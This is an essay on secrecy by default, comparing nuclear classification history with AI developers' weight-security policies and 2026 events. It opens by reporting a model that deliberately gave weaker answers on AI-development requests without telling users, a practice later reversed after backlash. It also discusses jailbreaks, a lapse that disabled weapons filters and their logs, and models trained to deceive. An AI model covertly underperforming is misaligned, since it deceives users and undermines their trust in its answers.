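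Quiet measures can destroy trust if they deceive the people they affect. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development, without telling the user. This gave users reason to doubt every answer. Fortune (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the safeguard so that the model either refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user in both cases. Users could accept the restriction once they knew about it.

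## What secrecy by default cost governments

Governments have guarded information by default for much longer than AI companies have. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, before anyone has judged whether it is dangerous. The reasoning resembles the asymmetry claim, since officials can release a secret later but can't take it back once it is out. Eighty years of practice give some evidence of whether people relax a protective default when it proves unnecessary, and what harm it does until they do.

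### Information that is born secret

Classification usually starts when an official judges that releasing a document would harm national security and marks it secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for nuclear weapons by creating a category called Restricted Data. The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. This information is restricted even if nobody marks it, and it stays restricted until the government decides to release it.

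According to the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, the American classification system split in two in 1946, when nuclear information got its own statute. *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress was continuing the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept nuclear information as a separate category.

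Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". A physicist who works out a weapon design at home, without seeing a government document, has created Restricted Data. Publishing it is a crime if the physicist has reason to believe publication will harm the United States or help another country. According to *Born secret* on Kris Yotam's wiki, scholars consider the doctrine unique in American law because it can criminalize discussing information that is already public. The Energy Department itself has called the doctrine controversial.

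In 1979, government lawyers defended the rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created by pointing to the circumstances in which Congress had adopted it. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, they argued that the idea was "not so surprising", since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also made the production of fissionable materials a government monopoly. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and the public knew little about it. The American monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949, but the definition of Restricted Data has hardly changed. The 1954 act tells the government to keep reviewing what it can release, but sets no date by which anything must become public.

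### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The doctrine faced its main test in 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The Energy Department asked the magazine not to publish, and when it refused, the government sued.

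In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March, held a full hearing a week later, and then granted an injunction. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* quotes him as reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Nobody would then be alive to use the right to publish.

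Warren applied the asymmetry claim to a magazine article, comparing a loss of press freedom, which a later court could restore, with a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. But the injunction probably did very little to prevent anyone from building a hydrogen bomb, because four foreign governments had already tested one and the information was easier to find than the US government had suggested.

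*United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's (MTSU) encyclopedia of the First Amendment, describes the case as one of the few in which an American court has stopped a publication in this way. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but MTSU reports that seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants weren't allowed to read.

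The lawsuit also encouraged people to look for the secret. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, describes "nuclear 'hobbyists'" who wanted to prove that the information wasn't secret. One of them, Charles Hansen, explained the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The Press Connection, a newspaper in Madison, printed the letter in full on 16 September. The next day, the Justice Department dropped its cases against The Progressive and a student newspaper in Berkeley, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The Progressive published Morland's article that November.

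The injunction delayed the article by about eight months and made it famous. No country is known to have used the article to build a hydrogen bomb. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

### What overclassification costs

Secrecy costs money even when it is justified. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, estimated the total cost each year through fiscal year 2017. Its figure for government and contractors together rose from about $5.6 billion in 1995 to $18.4 billion in the final year, roughly doubling after inflation.

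Those totals cover guards, safes, staff vetting and secure computers for all classified information, so they don't measure the cost of needless secrecy. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. Even if the same were true of all classified material, releasing three quarters of it would not save three quarters of the money, because a guarded building costs almost as much to run when it is mostly empty.

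The larger costs don't appear in any budget. In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one whose costs nobody has to weigh against its benefits. It also argued that the government could protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall. Justice Potter Stewart had made the same point in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He warned that if everything is classified, people stop taking classification seriously.

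Officials have also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to withhold documents about experiments on humans if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In some of those experiments, researchers had injected hospital patients with plutonium. Much of the story remained hidden until the 1990s, by which time most of the patients had died.

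The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes what happened when agencies kept information from one another. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect, had a US visa. Two months later it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. In June 2001, FBI agents investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing saw photographs from the CIA's surveillance of Mihdhar, but nobody told them about his visa. The CIA did not get the two men onto a watchlist until late August, less than three weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

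Classification was only part of the problem before the September 11 attacks. Officials also misunderstood the legal rules on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and some failed to see what mattered. The attacks might have gone ahead even if the agencies had shared everything, but the 9/11 Commission blamed excessive classification and compartmentalization for making such failures more likely.

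### Inventions the Patent Office kept secret

It is hard to measure what people would have done with information they never received. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) found an unusually good opportunity to measure this in the Second World War, when the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from telling anyone about the invention or seeking a patent abroad. The orders were most common in advanced fields such as radar and electronics. At the end of the war, the office cancelled nearly all of them at once.

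Gross could therefore track inventions and companies before, during and after a period of compulsory secrecy, and compare them with others that the orders had not affected. He found that the policy appears to have succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view. It also restricted commercial use of the inventions and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them.

Companies subject to the orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. This is important evidence against the idea that the effects of excess security are fully reversible. The government lifted the orders quickly and almost completely, as the asymmetry claim requires, yet some effects lasted another 15 years.

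Officials did not choose at random which inventions to keep secret, so Gross's results depend on how similar the comparison inventions were. Demand for military technology also changed when the war ended. But his study is better evidence of lasting costs than the Los Alamos stand-down, because auditors had no similar laboratory that had kept working to compare Los Alamos with.

### Why officials classify too much

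An official who releases something harmful may lose a job or go to prison, while one who keeps something harmless secret will probably face no consequences. The 9/11 Commission observed that agencies threatened their staff with criminal, civil and administrative penalties for sharing too much, but had no punishment for sharing too little.

Under the newsvendor rule, if an official faces no penalty for needless secrecy, the cost of overshooting (Co) is zero and the fraction Cu / (Cu + Co) is 1. The official should then choose enough secrecy to cover every conceivable danger, however unlikely. This choice is sensible for the official but harms the public.

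The aftermath of the *Progressive* case fits this pattern. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a 1979 newspaper report preserved by the CIA, said Energy Department officials were more intent on catching the leaker than on prosecuting the newspaper that printed the information. There is little sign that anyone faced consequences for classifying a letter about published sources.

Needless controls are easier to notice at a company than in government. A researcher who can't run an experiment knows what is missing and which rule is responsible, while the FBI agents looking at photographs of Mihdhar didn't know to ask about his visa because they didn't know he had one.

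### What secrecy protected

Wartime secrecy did keep the bomb from Germany and Japan. In August 1945, German physicists interned at an English country house were astonished to hear about Hiroshima on the radio, and some at first refused to believe it.

The secrecy around the Manhattan Project failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from the laboratory. All three had access through their jobs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

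American officials didn't know how much they had lost. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and Fuchs did not confess until January 1950. For most of that time, a government that judged its security by the thefts it had detected would have thought its secrets were fairly safe.

Secrecy can reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. The use of the bomb in 1945 then revealed an even more valuable fact, that such a weapon could work.

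Five governments worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb before the design was published. The United States tested its first full-scale device in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb using the same principle in 1955, followed by Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. The design was not published until 1979, eleven years after France's test. For most of that time, secrecy by default mainly kept the design from people who could not have built the weapon, although it may have slowed other countries before they succeeded.

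### A file is easier to guard than an idea

A developer that restricts only a model's weights mostly avoids the greatest harm of government secrecy, which is that people lack information they need, because people can use a model without having its weights. If the CIA's information about Mihdhar had been in a guarded model, FBI agents could have asked the model about him without being able to copy it. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, and outside evaluators who need the same access, would still lack what they need.

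Fuchs could carry the design of a bomb in his head, but nobody can memorise two terabytes of model weights. Someone leaking them has to copy the file, and a company can monitor copying attempts much more closely than a laboratory can monitor conversations.

A successful theft of weights may do more damage, however. A reader of Morland's article would still have needed plutonium, factories and a working atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb, but a thief with a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. This strengthens the case for guarding weights closely by default. The history of classification is mainly a reason not to hide everything around them as well.

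Training methods, research results and safety test findings are all knowledge, so keeping them secret is likely to cause the same problems that secrecy has caused governments. Brundage's proposal to guard mainly the weights would avoid most of these problems.

### The NSA and research on codes

In late 2026 the US government asked AI companies to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast in this area. The companies had not broken encryption in general but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

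The officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. In this respect a pause was a substitute for better security, because it would leave no new discoveries to steal.

VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three had. Anthropic had held back such work since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering stricter rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive work and insist that the agency see important results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

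Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but did not mention a pause.

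They did, however, endorse an argument against one. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), written the day before, argues that people should distinguish caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports giving defenders time to respond before a weakness becomes public. But she argues that people trust codes because researchers have tried for decades to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

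A case from cryptography partly supports her view. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, invented a method for sending secret messages between people who have never shared a key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. But in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented essentially the same method and published it, and it became one of the foundations of internet security. GCHQ's secrecy therefore kept the idea from the rest of the world for only four of those 24 years.

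Even so, four years can be valuable if defenders use them. The NSA has urged a faster move to post-quantum codes, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Keeping an attack secret protects those who have not yet moved, and the secrecy can end once they have. Stopping the research is harder to justify, because defenders also need to know which of their codes are unsafe.

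Anthropic has already lost nearly two months of work to the pause, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be about two thirds of that lead, although the pause affects one field of research and the 90 days refer to AI models in general. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the work that Americans can't.

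The proposed rules could also revive a strange feature of the born-secret doctrine, under which people could be barred from reading their own work. The other source told Reuters that this might happen to some foreign cryptographers at American companies if the government classified their work.

### What deadlines and reviews have achieved

Governments have released far more information under deadlines than under general duties to review it. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historically valuable records automatically after 25 years unless they could justify an exemption. This moved the burden of justification from those who wanted a record released to those who wanted it kept secret. Agencies released about 400 million pages in fiscal years 1996 and 1997 together, more than in the previous 16 years combined.

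Restricted Data was exempt from the deadline, but checking for it soon slowed the release of other records. Members of Congress worried that nuclear secrets were being released by accident with ordinary papers, and in 1998 Congress required agencies to check records page by page unless the records were highly unlikely to contain such secrets. By 2000 the number of pages released each year had fallen by more than half, though agencies had probably dealt with the easiest records first, which may explain part of the drop.

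Some agencies also tried to take back information that was already public. ISOO found in 2006 that they had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives. In a sample of these records, about a quarter clearly did not qualify for classification, and another eighth were doubtful. Most did qualify, so some of the original releases had been mistakes.

Outside reviewers are more willing to release information than the agencies that own it. The 1995 order also set up an appeals panel with members from several agencies, which has released at least part of most of the documents it has ruled on. This suggests that an agency shouldn't be the only judge of its own secrets. It doesn't mean that most secrets are needless, because people appeal the decisions that look weakest.

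Governments can keep records secret even past a deadline set by law. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on the assassination of President Kennedy within 25 years, unless the president certified that a particular release would do harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the exception, and many of the last documents came out only in March 2025, more than seven years late. The Moynihan Commission wanted a general law under which secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them, but Congress never passed one.

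The wartime patent orders ended much more cleanly. The government had imposed them because of the war, so once the war ended it was hard to argue that the reason still applied.

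## How current policies set the default

A developer's security policy can require strong protection for a new model until tests show that the model is not dangerous, or only after tests show that it is dangerous. Both policies lead to the same security level when the tests are clear, but to different levels when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

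### The precaution on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 it sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which guards against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 is meant to stop more sophisticated thieves and adds filters that block help with weapons. A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

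From October 2024, the policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below such a threshold. Anthropic explained when it announced the Opus 4 decision that the higher standard also applies when it has not yet determined how far a model is from the threshold.

The decision began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic judged that ASL-2 was enough for it, but the model had improved at tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. The company therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections running before they were required, and it expected to spend time fixing problems with them.

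Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had still not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, and that such judgements take longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. It did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4.

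Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2. By February 2026, the company was describing its most powerful models as able to give amateurs significant help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would therefore have needed the ASL-3 controls within a year anyway, though this doesn't show that Opus 4 itself needed them.

### Which thieves the standard covers

ASL-3 is supposed to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The table shows which attackers count.

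| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders** | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and their own zero-day attacks |
| **States** | Broad campaigns that use no novel attack | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| **Insiders** | Staff with no access to systems that process weights | Staff who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

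Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

The standard has excluded insiders since 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic calls the change a minor revision.

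The company's policy no longer requires protection against employees who can request access to systems that process weights, and critics doubted that this change was minor. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees could request access, and it might have been a large share of the technical staff. Hackers also often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand its own insiders may not withstand organised criminals, even though the policy still requires protection against them.

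In the list of past changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that the weapons danger that motivates ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the model, so they don't significantly affect the risk.

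This answer is reasonable when an insider keeps the copy or passes it to a single buyer. It is much weaker when the insider publishes the file, because that gives an unguarded model to the many people Anthropic is worried about. A single employee could do this, and the company could not undo the leak, whereas it can often fix a jailbreak within weeks.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old wording. The timing is suggestive, but temporary measures might have satisfied the old wording, and outsiders don't have enough evidence to know. Anthropic narrowly met at least one other requirement. Under the standard, 5 to 10 per cent of employees were expected to work on security, and 5.2 per cent did.

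A later dispute concerned the companies whose data centres Anthropic uses. A member of Anthropic's staff understood the standard to cover those companies' employees who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. A critic replied that this still left out hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, some of them outside Anthropic.

### The August 2026 risk report

Fifteen months later, Anthropic was guarding much more capable models under the same standard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, describes ten controls on the weights, including hardware security keys, approval by two people and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version, which doesn't identify the six.

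Anthropic still does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days. In 2025, its reason was that it expected Opus 4 to add little to what such states could already do. That reason no longer holds, because a model that finds thousands of software flaws would certainly be useful to an intelligence agency. Anthropic now says that no frontier developer can stop these attackers, which reflects what the company can achieve more than how much security its models need.

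Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Every barrier to distillation or anonymous use also makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic also disclosed a lapse in applying its own safeguards. From May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, until April 2026, about 50,000 outside workers who give feedback on Claude's answers had access to it without the filters against biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The lapse did not expose any weights, but it shows that a company may not follow its written default in practice.

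### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. For each danger, the July version lists what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

ASL-3 is now a minimum that Anthropic says it will maintain or improve. Anthropic thinks models that reach either of two further thresholds would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. A model would reach the first if it could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It would reach the second if it could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers, or if automated research doubled the pace of AI progress.

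SL4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry. If a model reaches the new-weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. If a model reaches the research threshold, the company plans ambitious security research and much closer monitoring of its internal work.

The burden of proof has shifted too. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that accompanies the policy, Anthropic promises the wider protections against new weapons "if and when we determine" that a model has the relevant ability. This wording requires no added protection when a case is undecided, whereas the 2025 rule required the higher standard. Anthropic still recommends that developers in general make a strong argument that their models are safe.

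The company also doesn't promise to stop if it can't reach a security level. It will delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors, or if all of them have contained the risk and it has not. Otherwise it can publish its assessment and go ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it.

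Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Every company can say this about its rivals, so a policy based on this argument may restrain nobody. Anthropic can still pause when its policy doesn't require it to, as it did when it postponed its next training run.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its roadmap sets 1 July 2027 as the target date for hardening its internal systems. The company aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by then. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation slows its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. The roadmap does not include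 the test results.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, rates models as High or Critical for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. The rule for Critical models, quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that rating, so a forecast can raise the security level before training has finished.

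In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive proof that it met the threshold, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

The ratings' security requirements are less clear. The 2025 framework describes security for High models in general terms and doesn't specify which attackers that security should stop. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the security controls for that rating. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is rated Critical. If the outside reviews of OpenAI's security are right, whatever the company now requires for a Critical model falls short of SL4.

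OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 framework recommends about SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could largely automate it. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these capabilities. Outsiders can compare the company's security with a RAND level more easily than they can compare OpenAI's with its general description. But Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the industry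 and says that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no security level. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. A company that can't meet its own standard may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's change in May 2025 would probably have been lawful under this rule. Breaking a published framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

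Anthropic has proposed similar legislation. It would require developers to publish and follow a framework, name the executive responsible for it and issue a risk report at least every six months.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a default. Companies that sign it promise adequate security for the most capable models throughout their lifecycle, including training. Each company chooses which attackers it intends to stop, but it must consider insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also account for both the abilities it expects the model to have and those it has already found. If the remaining risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must reduce it before going further.

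The security commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, and a thief would gain little from such a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate security for general-purpose models with systemic risk whether or not their developers sign, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

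### A higher default for internal models

Most of these rules work best for models a company plans to release, because releasing a model gives the company a reason to finish testing it. But many models are never released. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic says it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2.

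*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a higher default for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one. These models would need at least enough security to stop the attackers that RAND's SL4 is meant for. Besides unusually capable models, the proposal would cover copies without safeguards, copies that testers have trained to bring out dangerous skills, and models that researchers have deliberately taught to deceive or cheat.

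A company would need a complete inventory of its internal models and an automated way to decide which ones to evaluate fully. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the closest existing equivalent, but it can miss a model that nobody evaluates. It also leaves out models that are more dangerous than the public version but not clearly Critical.

A developer could put a rarely used test model on an isolated network with little disruption to its other work, since no customers would lose access. Model 2 would be much harder to isolate because Anthropic's staff use it heavily. The companies also appear to be below SL4 now, so a strict version of the rule would stop them from using their best internal models until they had upgraded their security. They already have some SL4 measures in place. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on staff devices.

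Anthropic took a milder precaution with Model 2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company first used the model internally only where its controls were better. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review beforehand was short and relied mostly on tests of earlier versions. He also complains that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3".

### Which decision rule each policy resembles

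None of these policies states a probability of danger or a formula. The table matches each one with the rule it most resembles.

| Policy | What settles an uncertain case | Closest decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The higher level applies until Anthropic shows that the model is far enough below the threshold | Securing the weights until more is known |
| Anthropic, 2026 | ASL-3 stays, and going further depends partly on rivals | Expected loss, counting mainly the risk the company adds |
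| OpenAI | A forecast of Critical ability is enough | Expected loss with a pessimistic estimate |
| Google DeepMind | Early warning signs prompt preparation | Preparing to secure the weights later |
| SB 53 | The company's own framework | None |
| EU code | The company's estimate of present and expected abilities | Expected loss with a limit on acceptable risk |
| Higher default for internal models | The high level applies to a whole class of models | Maximin, limited to that class |

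Anthropic's 2025 rule resembles maximin, the strategy of choosing the option with the best worst case, but it is less strict. Anthropic chose a moderate level of security and said that it might reverse the decision. A developer following maximin would have prepared for the strongest attackers and been very slow to relax its security.

"We can't rule it out" is a good reason for more security only if the next level isn't too burdensome. The phrase could describe a 3 or a 40 per cent chance of danger. In the example with three security levels, a 3 per cent chance justified the middle level but not the high one. A developer can therefore reasonably adopt something like ASL-3 whenever it is in doubt. If the same phrase triggered SL5, the developer might have to work under SL5 almost permanently, because tests rarely exclude a danger completely. A policy for the most burdensome levels therefore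 needs at least a rough probability of danger.

Minimax regret does not appear in the table. To use it, a company would have to estimate what it loses by over-securing an ordinary model, and none of these policies requires that estimate.

### What other high-risk industries do

Every company policy described here has the same weakness: the company writes the standard, judges whether it has met it and decides what follows if it has not. Mitch and colleagues looked at how seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, deal with this problem. Government agencies or industry groups set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security.

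The study found that an effective regime needs an overseer with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. Of these elements, SB 53 has some enforcement but no common security requirement. Google DeepMind's framework sets fairly clear security levels, but nobody outside the company enforces them.

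Mitch and colleagues then compare four ways of governing AI security.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

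These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and no country has tried all four approaches on AI developers. But the reasoning behind them is plausible. An industry group that sets a demanding standard may lose members, and a government that relies on its buying power can't influence a company that doesn't want its business. Only the first approach covers every high-risk developer and so removes the excuse that rivals are doing less. It includes inspections, government hackers who test the defences, and the power to suspend a company's operations.

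Even matching security to risk doesn't settle the default. A developer would register and assess its model, and the regulator would then assign a security tier based on the risk. A model still in training has no reliable assessment, so the regulator would have to give it a provisional tier. A high tier would require the developer to show that the model poses no unusual risk before relaxing security, while a low tier would leave the weights less protected until someone showed that the model was dangerous.
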